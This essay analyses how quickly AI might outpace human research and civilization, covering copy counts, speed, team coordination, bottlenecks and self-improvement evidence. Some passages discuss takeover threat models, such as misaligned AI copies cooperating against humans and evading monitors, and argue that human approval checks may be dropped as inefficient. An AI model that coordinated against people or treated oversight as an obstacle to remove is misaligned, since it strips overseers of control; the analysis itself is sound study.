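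In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expects the computers that train such an AI to be able to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes may limit them. He asks what a national security adviser should think if 50 million such geniuses appeared somewhere in the world, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Each would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, so Amodei also assumes some advantage in intelligence.

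The claim that no gap is needed therefore holds only if the AIs are compared with excellent professionals. All these AIs are far more capable than a typical person, and that gap matters because even a hundred million copies of someone who can't learn quantum mechanics could not do a physicist's work.

### How many copies existing computers could run

*Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, collects earlier estimates, including one of about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 running in parallel. A commenter argued that the number of copies on one company's computers would matter for only a few months, because human-level AIs would soon be running on most of the world's computers.

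Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects to the assumption that a company would fill its training computers with millions of copies of its AI. A company trying to build a better AI also needs chips for experiments and for training the next model, and cloud providers use most of their chips to serve customers.

Estimates also depend heavily on how one counts workers. In October 2025, OpenAI had enough computing power for about 10^25 calculations a day. If a human brain performs 10^15 a second, that is equivalent to roughly 100,000 brains. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that OpenAI could deploy about seven million digital workers, counting only work that AI could already do. A few months later, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimated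 6.8 million for the entire world. It assumed that each AI worker writes about 100 tokens a second but works only 40 hours a week, and that half the available capacity is idle.

The most recent estimate is much higher. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) starts from the supply of fast memory, which limits how many AI chips factories can make. It multiplies the number of chips that manufacturers could produce from 2025 through 2027 by the number of agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using the best models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper and more efficient model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents.

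The number of agents that can run at once is rising quickly because there are more chips and they run models more efficiently. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of computing power could support almost 1.8 times as many agents as before.

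By the end of 2027, the world may have enough chips to run an AI population close to the one Karnofsky imagined for 2036. So far, the agents are not as good as the ones he imagined, as Epoch AI's tests on its own office work showed. In an October 2026 article on whether AI can automate AI research and development, Epoch AI also answered "Not yet". Li and Bye count each running session of a model as an agent, and a session may do an hour's work in minutes or waste a night on a mistake.

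### How speed can make up for numbers

Suppose AI does reach equal quality. A simple formula shows how speed and numbers would combine:

research effort = s × N^λ

N is the number of researchers and s is their speed, where 1 is normal human speed. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much effort increases when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the effort. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises effort by only 41%, and doubling the effort takes four times as many researchers.

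UNESCO counted almost nine million full-time researchers in 2018, so 10 million is a reasonable round number for humanity. AI copies of equal quality match their effort when

s = (human researchers / AI copies)^λ

| AI copies | Speed needed if λ = 1 | Speed needed if λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 million | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10 million | 1 | 1 |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 0.32 |

A million AI copies would need to run at ten times human speed to match humanity if parallel work has no diminishing returns (λ = 1), but at only about 3.2 times human speed if λ is 0.5. Diminishing returns favor the side with fewer, faster minds because they reduce the value of the other side's numbers. If AIs outnumbered humans, a high λ would favor the AIs instead.

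Speed matters more than the number of researchers because a fast researcher learns from each attempt before choosing the next. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each of which takes a person a month and depends on the result of the previous step. Ten people still need ten months, while one person working ten times as fast needs one month. People working in parallel also duplicate each other's discoveries.

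AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. If the copies were as good as human researchers, their effort under the formula would be 5 times humanity's with λ at 1, and almost 16 times with λ at 0.5.

Working hours should also count as speed, which changes Li and Bye's figures. If λ is 0.5, 140 million full-time human researchers would produce 3.7 times the effort of 10 million. But 33 million agents working nonstop, each doing the weekly work of 4.2 people, would produce 7.6 times as much as the 10 million, because the same work would be split among fewer minds. In practice, only a few percent of those agents would do research, and three percent of them would be between one and five million.

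With a fixed amount of computing power, a company must choose between more copies and faster ones. Hanson assumed that the cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed. If that is right and λ is below 1, the company should run the fewest and fastest copies it can. On today's hardware, however, cost rises faster than speed. In February 2026 Anthropic offered a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran up to 2.5 times as fast for six times the price. Spending the same money on six times as many ordinary copies would multiply effort by 6^λ, or 2.45 if λ is 0.5. At these prices, the fast mode is the better buy only if λ is about 0.5 or less.

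### What economists know about λ

The exponent comes from Charles Jones's paper *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). In his model,

new technology per year = constant × N^λ × A^φ

where A is the existing level of technology and φ (phi) measures how much that level helps or hinders further progress. Jones expected λ to be between 0 and 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work.

Unfortunately, a long record of steady growth does not reveal λ. If the number of researchers and the level of technology both grow at constant rates, the model implies

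growth of technology / growth of researchers = λ/(1 − φ)

Computer chips illustrate the problem. Shulman cites data from a period in which the computing power a dollar buys rose a millionfold, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. This is about 20 doublings of performance for 4.2 doublings of effort, a ratio of 4.8. That ratio fits a λ of 1 with a φ of 0.79 and a λ of 0.5 with a φ of 0.90 equally well. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), the source of these figures, uses a λ of 1 in its main calculations, but the chip data don't establish that value.

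Shulman's argument uses the historical ratio of research effort to chip performance, in which each doubling of performance required about 16% more research effort. If AIs did the research, the same doubling would let twice as many of them run, so the research workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty of the work. This feedback requires that the historical ratio continues and that AIs can supply everything research requires. The argument doesn't require a value for λ, although a company choosing between faster AIs and more of them would need one.

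Even a good estimate of λ for people might not apply to AI. When a country doubles its number of scientists, many of the new ones are less able than those it already had, whereas a copy of an AI is as able as the original. This would make λ higher for AI. But new scientists also bring their own training and ideas, which a copy does not, and this would make λ lower for AI.

### Whether copies have different ideas

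Hanson's ems (brain emulations) are copied from hundreds of different people, whereas a company with one leading model would run copies of that model alone, and these would tend to share the same blind spots.

Current models often give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. Using different models adds less variety than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

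Shared mistakes matter most when a group combines its judgments. If N copies each estimate something, and the average correlation between their errors is r, they are only as informative as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent ones. For questions such as which research direction will succeed, adding copies would soon be nearly useless.

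Similarity between copies is much less of a drawback when they work on different problems. A thousand identical chemists can test a thousand different compounds. Companies can also make copies differ by giving them different instructions, records or experience, and Amodei suggests training some groups further for particular tasks. Shulman likewise expects large models to work as researchers and managers while many smaller ones handle the easy tasks. These methods may produce specialists without producing original thinkers, because all the copies would still see physics and biology roughly as the original model did.

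### Teams of AI agents

AI copies have some advantages over human colleagues. They can read each other's complete working notes in seconds, they don't compete for promotion, and a manager can create a hundred of them for an afternoon's work. But experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that these advantages don't guarantee that the copies will work well together.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a question among several other agents, which search for information at the same time. This system scored 90% higher than a single agent on an internal test of research questions. It used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times as many for a single agent. Early versions sometimes created 50 agents for a simple question.

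*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, task and organization. On a financial analysis task that divides easily, a team with a central coordinator did 81% better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a task. So better models may have less to gain from teamwork, at least on tasks that one agent can finish.

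Larger teams of agents have had some of the same coordination problems as human teams. The software company Cursor, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), first let 20 agents coordinate as equals through a shared file. They spent most of their time waiting for each other and did about as much work as two or three agents, which corresponds to a λ between 0.2 and 0.4 in the effort formula. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had some agents plan the work and others carry it out. Hundreds of agents organized this way wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week, and the browser could display simple websites.

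Copies of an AI can share a large project, but because they are alike, they may all end up doing the same part of it. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), by Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. The agents worked well in parallel while there were many separate tests to pass. But compiling the Linux operating system was in effect one giant test, so they all found the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and 16 agents did no better than one. Carlini solved this by using an existing compiler for most of the files, so that each agent had different files to fix.

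In both projects, the benefit of adding agents depended on how well someone had divided the work, and people designed the successful arrangements. Neither project gave a human team the same task, so they don't show whether agents coordinate better than people. Agents did much better on the parts that tests could check, and most scientific problems don't come with a set of tests. The models have improved since and may become better at dividing work themselves. For now, the speed at which copies can exchange messages is not enough reason to assume that λ is close to 1 for AI.

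### Whether all the AIs are on one side

Adding up the world's AI agents makes sense only if they work together. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google's and Meta's AI labs used perhaps another 15%. Much of the rest served cloud customers or ran services such as recommendation systems. Li and Bye's estimate of 33 to 171 million agents falls to 3 to 17 million for a company with a tenth of the chips.

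The AIs don't need a common purpose to advance science. AIs at rival companies all add to what everyone knows if they publish their discoveries. But if the companies keep their results secret, their AIs may solve the same problems twice, and this duplication would make the useful effort much smaller than one would expect from the number of agents.

In a conflict, AIs that obey rival owners may work against each other. Karnofsky considers the objection that no one could bring down civilization because many companies and governments would have AI. He replies that this balance would not protect people if the AIs had their own goals and were willing to cooperate against humans, since the total numbers of AIs and humans would then matter. He is right if the AIs had such goals and would cooperate, but his essay assumes from the start that they would cooperate and leaves the reasons for later.

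Separate ownership may also divide AI copies less than it appears to, because thousands of companies rent the same few models. If training gave one of those models a harmful goal, its copies at rival companies would share that goal and might predict each other's behavior well enough to cooperate with little communication. However, the companies give their copies different instructions and can use other models to monitor them. The division between countries is less even than the division between companies. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China.

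### People who also use AI

The example assumes that the 10 million human researchers work at normal speed, without AI, but in reality the AI would have to outpace people who have AI tools of their own. If those tools doubled every human researcher's speed, a million independent copies would need to work at 20 times the original human speed when λ is 1, or 6.3 times when λ is 0.5.

If people can use the same models, the relevant gap is between AI acting alone and people working with AI. An AI's owner can get the results it would produce alone by letting it work alone. People with AI therefore fall behind only if they can't obtain an equally good AI, if it doesn't do what they want, or if they insist on taking part in work that would go better without them. The size of the gap depends on what the people contribute.

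A person's contribution can be small or negative when the AI is already better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help where the people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, but the doctors who had access often did not follow it.

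In 2005, two amateur chess players using three ordinary computers won an online tournament against grandmasters who also had computers, because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in each position. Since then, chess programs have become so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse.

A simple calculation shows how faster AI can make a useful reviewer into an obstacle. Suppose an AI takes a hours to finish a task and gets it right with probability p. A person then spends h hours checking and correcting it, which raises the probability to q. The person increases the number of correct results per hour only if

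q/p > 1 + h/a

Suppose a person takes one hour to check the AI's work on a task, and the check raises the success rate from 60% to 90%, a factor of 1.5. If the AI needs ten hours for the task, checking makes it take only 1.1 times as long and is worthwhile. If the AI becomes 50 times as fast and needs only 12 minutes, checking makes the task take 6 times as long. The AI would then produce four times as many correct results without the person, even though the person checks as well as before.

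This assumes that a failure wastes only the time spent on it and that someone can tell afterwards which results were right. A mistake in a bridge or a vaccine does far more harm, so a slow check can still be worthwhile. People also contribute things that faster thinking doesn't replace, such as unpublished know-how, legal authority, knowledge of what they themselves want, and manual labor. Shulman imagines AIs coaching untrained workers through headsets while robots are scarce, so that people become more valuable "for their hands than their heads".

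Shulman nevertheless expects competition to remove people from most decisions. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he says companies run entirely by AIs would be so much faster and cheaper that they would gradually drive out those that rely on human judgment. Suppose a project takes 30 days of work and one day of human approval. If AI cuts the work to an hour, a company that keeps the approval step needs 25 hours, and a rival that drops it needs one. A country could require all its companies to keep human approval, but it would then face the same problem with countries that didn't.

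## What slows progress however intelligent the AI is

A company that stops requiring human approval still has to wait for cells to grow and concrete to set. These steps are bottlenecks, parts of research or production that more intelligence speeds up little or not at all. If bottlenecks take up most of the time between an idea and a working result, an AI far more capable than any human scientist might advance technology only slightly faster than people do.

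### How much time a bottleneck costs

Suppose that nothing can shorten a share f of research time and that AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole then runs faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/k)

Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if some of its steps have to run one after another. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

If a project lasts ten months and people spend two of them waiting for experiments, f is 0.2. An AI that does the other eight months of work ten times as fast finishes the project in 2.8 months, a speed-up of about 3.6. An AI that does that work a hundred times as fast finishes in 2.08 months, a speed-up of about 4.8. The second AI works ten times as fast as the first but finishes only about three weeks sooner, and even an infinitely fast AI would need two months for the experiments.

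Shortening the wait helps much more. If the AI that works ten times as fast also plans its experiments well enough to need only one month of waiting, it finishes in 1.8 months, sooner than the infinitely fast AI that waits two months. The disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore mostly about how large f is in each field and how much intelligence can reduce it.

### The marginal returns to intelligence

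Economists ask how much more a farm would grow with one extra worker and no extra land. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed asking the same question about intelligence, and called the answer the "marginal returns to intelligence". He listed five factors that may keep these returns low:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells divide and animals age at a pace that thinking doesn't change.
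- Data may be missing. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm that it existed until 2012, after they had built a large enough particle collider.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, as with the weather.
- People impose limits through laws, clinical trials and reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws set limits that no design can pass, such as the speed of light.

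Amodei expects some of these limits to loosen with time because an AI can look for ways around them, such as experiments on cells in a dish that might replace experiments on animals. He thinks AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a speed-up of about ten. Under Amdahl's law, that requires f to be below 0.1, so his forecast depends on AI removing most of the waiting in biology.

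Clinical trials show how this could happen and where it would stop. By the usual statistical standards, a trial that compares a drug with a placebo needs roughly

participants per group = 16 × (spread of outcomes / average effect of the drug)²

A drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many trial participants. Amodei points out that trials are slow partly because so many drugs barely work, and an AI that designed better drugs would make trials smaller. But smaller trials are not always shorter. To learn whether patients survive for five years, researchers have to wait five years, whether they have 100 patients or 10,000. A blood marker that reliably predicted survival would shorten the wait, but researchers would first have to run the long trials to show that it does.

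Simulations and robots can speed up research only partly. Engineers can test a wing on a computer because they know the equations for air flow, but nobody can simulate a human body well enough to skip testing a drug on people. A robot can run a laboratory day and night, but each chemical reaction still takes just as long.

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a more general form of the dispute. Suppose someone took the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans understood the plans and wanted to help, they would first need centuries to build coal, oil, steel, aluminium, plastics and microchip industries. Those who expect fast progress reply that a superintelligence would design robots to build the factories. Sceptics answer that people would have to build those robots, and that their industry is not advanced enough. The first group then suggests engineered microbes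 or some cleverer use of existing machines. Alexander thinks the argument ends in claims about what a much smarter mind could invent, which people are not smart enough to judge.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses the reply as a formula. Its model divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do. Each 1% improvement in AI technology makes AI work cheaper and also shrinks the human-only share by μ%. If μ is 0.5, the technology has to become four times as good to halve that share. The model assumes that people and AI do all the work, so it leaves out bottlenecks in computing power. It also doesn't settle how large μ is, which is what the two sides disagree about.

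### Adoption and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing an AI method is only the first of several stages. Companies must then turn it into products, people must start to use them, and organizations must change how they work. More intelligence does little to speed up the later stages. Factories, for instance, took about forty years to gain much from electric motors. The large savings came only after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors instead of one big steam engine and reorganized the work to match.

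Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. After such failures, hospitals have good reason to test the next program for a long time, however capable its developers say it is.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People owe most of their power to technology, and an AI would likewise need tools and permissions as well as ability. Society can decide how many of those tools and permissions to provide. They expect AI to do little better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests, because they think trained people are already close to the limit of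 what is possible in both.

The history of electricity is good evidence about how fast an economy adopts a new technology, but much weaker evidence about AI research, because an AI company can use a new model as soon as it finishes training. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes this distinction. It acknowledges that AI already helps to improve models, but suggests that better AI will probably remove fewer of the barriers to wider economic change than people assume. An AI could therefore get far ahead of human science while most of its ideas had yet to be used.

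### Diminishing returns

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond humans. That idea goes further than the claim that AI will outpace people. He argues that good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a single component can hold back all the others if it doesn't improve. He also notes that chips are approaching physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

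The last point depends on the unit of measurement. A chess program that gains Elo points at a steady rate improves its odds of winning exponentially. Thorstad's other reasons count against indefinite acceleration, but they don't rule out a burst of a few years that takes AI well above human level, which might be enough to outpace civilization.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress very fast compared with almost any other technology, but thinks that each further gain takes exponentially more resources and that better AI may be needed just to maintain the current pace. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

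Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, built the model that Naam links to. A simplified version works as follows:

1. Doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that training needs half as much computing power, raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points.
2. Ideas then become harder to find, so keeping up the same pace takes about twice as much research effort.
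3. The better model must therefore make research about twice as productive, or the pace will fall unless the company adds people or computers. This works out at roughly 15% more productivity for each point on the index.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. At that rate, the 4.5 points make research only about 50% more productive, so the loop is not self-sustaining. The loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's factor of five to ten. All these figures are rough. Cunningham and colleagues call theirs a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the gain per point has been rising.

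A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot. With their figures, its strength is 9% × 6.5, or about 0.59, where 1 is the threshold and 6.5 is how strongly the index responds to better algorithms. Each improvement thus leads to further improvements 0.59 times as large, and those lead to more:

1 + 0.59 + 0.59² + … = 1/(1 − 0.59) ≈ 2.4

If the loop's strength stayed constant, progress would eventually run about 2.4 times as fast as without the loop, then stop accelerating. So even if Naam is right that there will be no runaway explosion, AI could still greatly outpace human researchers.

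Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts" because AI will improve some parts of its own training more easily than others. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed. Progress on the easy parts then stalls until AI begins to improve the hard ones too.

### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

Six weeks after Naam wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, METR published evidence that AI R&D at one company had sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that no outside group had seen before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks interviewing about 15 people and reviewing employee surveys, figures on staff and computing power, and the performance of released and unreleased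 models.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain this. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lorica reports that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump followed by the old rate of progress could explain the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this conclusion because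 Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much AI must be speeding up individual researchers to double the pace of AI progress. That progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If each used to contribute half and compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast as before for total progress to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

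Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

pace of discovery ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

Making discoveries two to three times as fast on the same computers then requires four to nine times as much work. Because faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra thinks the present figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Such self-reports are unreliable, but the rough agreement is some evidence for her calculation.

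If Cotra is right, making researchers ten times as fast has only doubled the pace of progress, so bottlenecks are already important even in AI research. How much faster progress can get depends on the kind of bottleneck. Amdahl's law fits the figures if f, the share of the work that isn't sped up, is 0.44. The maximum speed-up is then 2.25, and Anthropic is already close to it. But if each tenfold increase in researchers' speed doubles the pace, which is closer to Cotra's model, another tenfold increase would bring progress to four times its original pace. METR did not see a bottleneck, which favors the second possibility, but the published figures fit both.

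Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions how much of the speed-up is due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computers for experiments, because they can test more ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If Anthropic had tripled its research compute beyond the usual growth, this alone would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half after allowing for such an increase. Compute would then be a more important limit than METR's summary suggests, and restricting it would be an effective way for governments to slow AI research.

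The AI Futures Project gave METR's report more weight than any other evidence when it revised its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. This is, roughly, AI that a company would choose alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

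These dates come from several methods, which are not independent, since most assume that a recent trend will continue. Simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The group's main model puts it in February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's estimate. A company close to a ceiling of 2.25 would miss all these dates.

### Computing power as the limit

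AI companies can copy researchers much faster than they can build data centers, so computing power for experiments is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Its importance depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. Economists often describe this with a more flexible version of Amdahl's law:

research effort = (f × E^ρ + (1 − f) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

E is the amount of experiments, L is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how easily one can replace the other. Setting ρ to −1 gives Amdahl's law again. The table shows how much research effort grows if f is 0.2 and the amount of experiments stays the same.

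| ρ | 10 times as much thinking | 100 times as much | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| −0.5 | 4.9 | 12.8 | 25 |
| 0 | 6.3 | 39.8 | No ceiling |

A modest change in ρ matters far more than a large change in the AI's abilities. In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used −0.5 in a model of AI progress. Alexander reports that Davidson chose this value because it was the one found in the most similar economic settings. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, assumes in effect that ρ is 0 for technology as a whole. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7 because labor accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundred times as much thinking would then produce 25 times as much research effort. But the 70% reflects current prices. If thinking became almost free and laboratories stayed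 scarce, research organizations might spend nearly all their money on laboratories, and more thinking would add very little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the parameter for AI research. They looked at how four companies changed their mix of staff and research computers between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. They report the parameter as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If it is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computers without limit, and if it is below 1, more thinking can only make up for the shortage up to a point.

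They got 2.58 when they counted computing power itself, and about zero when they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A value of zero means that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The results differ because the largest models have grown so much that each full-size experiment now costs more, even though computing has become cheaper.

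The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If the proportion changed over the years, both of Whitfill and Wu's results could be wrong.

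Davidson argues in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that limited computing power for experiments would probably not slow progress much. The largest models have grown faster than companies' total computing power, so companies can now run fewer full-size experiments, yet algorithms have continued to improve. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each small experiment needs. The continued improvement is good evidence that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. It is less clear that they could do so at ten times the present pace, since some methods that work in small models fail in large ones.

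Time can also limit progress, even if a company has plenty of computers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, examines how long it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. If the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into a year. If every generation takes at least a month because of training and testing, only a dozen or so fit into the following year. AI's abilities could still grow faster than exponentially, but they could not grow without limit by a fixed date.

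The time it takes to build chip factories also slows progress. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that a chip that costs $2 an hour to run but does the work of a skilled employee might earn $20 or even $200 an hour. Trillions of dollars would then go into chip production, and companies would assign hundreds of millions of AI workers to speed it up. But the chip manufacturer TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there only in late 2024. AI might shorten the planning and the search for faults, but builders would still have to pour the foundations and install the machines. If a software-driven acceleration lasted only a year or two, most of the new factories would open too late to contribute to it.

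### Fields that wait for the world

AI research has unusually few physical steps. Mathematics has even fewer, because a mathematician needs no laboratory and a computer can check a finished proof. Medicine has far more. In January 2020 Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but American regulators did not authorize it until December. If AI had designed the vaccine instantly, people would have had it two days sooner. Intelligence had mattered a great deal before then, though, because the fast design relied on years of research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA.

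Amdahl's law gives the gap that each kind of field requires. To double the pace of progress, AI must do the work that it can speed up faster by a factor of

k = (1 − f)/(0.5 − f)

| Share of time that AI can't shorten (f) | How much faster the rest must go to double the pace |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 2.7 times |
| 0.4 | 6 times |
| 0.49 | 51 times |
| 0.5 or more | Impossible |

A small gap is therefore enough to double the pace of progress in mathematics and much of software. The gap would have to be enormous in a field where waiting takes up almost half the time, and no gap is enough where waiting takes up more than half.

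These waits slow human scientists too, so they limit how quickly AI can pull ahead but don't prevent it from outpacing people. If f is 0.9, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as people would make progress only 11% faster. People could easily cancel that advantage by copying some of the AI's results or having better laboratories.

Waiting also matters less when researchers can do many things at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fixed lag of a few years would delay rapid progress but not cancel it. Suppose every new drug needs five years of trials, and AI starts ten times as many promising drugs each year. The number of drugs arriving each year stays the same for five years, then rises tenfold. This works only if there are enough laboratories and volunteers for all the trials, and if the drugs don't depend on each other's results. In ageing research, scientists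 may need to see how one treatment turns out before they can design a better one, so each trial's delay would add to the last.

An AI that outpaced people only in mathematics, software and AI research would not have outpaced civilization as a whole, because most of what technology does for people involves physical things such as food, medicines, electricity, buildings and machines. AI would also have to speed up biology and medicine, energy, materials and manufacturing, including production of the chips and robots it would need in the other fields. Cunningham and colleagues warn that progress in AI research may not carry over to these fields, because AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work.

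If an AI's abilities carry over to these fields, the size of the gap will matter less there than access to laboratories, factories and patients, and people now control nearly all of that access. An AI only slightly better than the best biologists could achieve more with a thousand automated laboratories than a vastly more intelligent one could with ten.

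## How large a lead gives lasting dominance

Faster progress gives an AI or its owner power over others only once the lead is large enough to win a conflict or make one pointless. Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to achieve complete domination. Whoever has it may never use it and may later lose it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which also requires the leader to be able to keep its position indefinitely.

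An advantage can be overwhelming for a while and then disappear. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945, but it had only around 50 of them in 1948 and lost the monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

### From a lead in time to a lead in technology

Suppose that two rivals improve their technology along the same path and one is ahead by a time T. If technology doubles every d, the leader's is better by a factor of

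lead = 2^(T/d)

A one-year lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of 8 if technology doubles every four months, and by a factor of about 1.2 if it doubles every four years. The factor also depends on which ability is measured. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI research skill doubles every three months in efficiency and every 14.6 months in the quality of results. At those rates, a company six months ahead of a rival would have an AI four times as efficient, but its results would be only 1.3 times as good.

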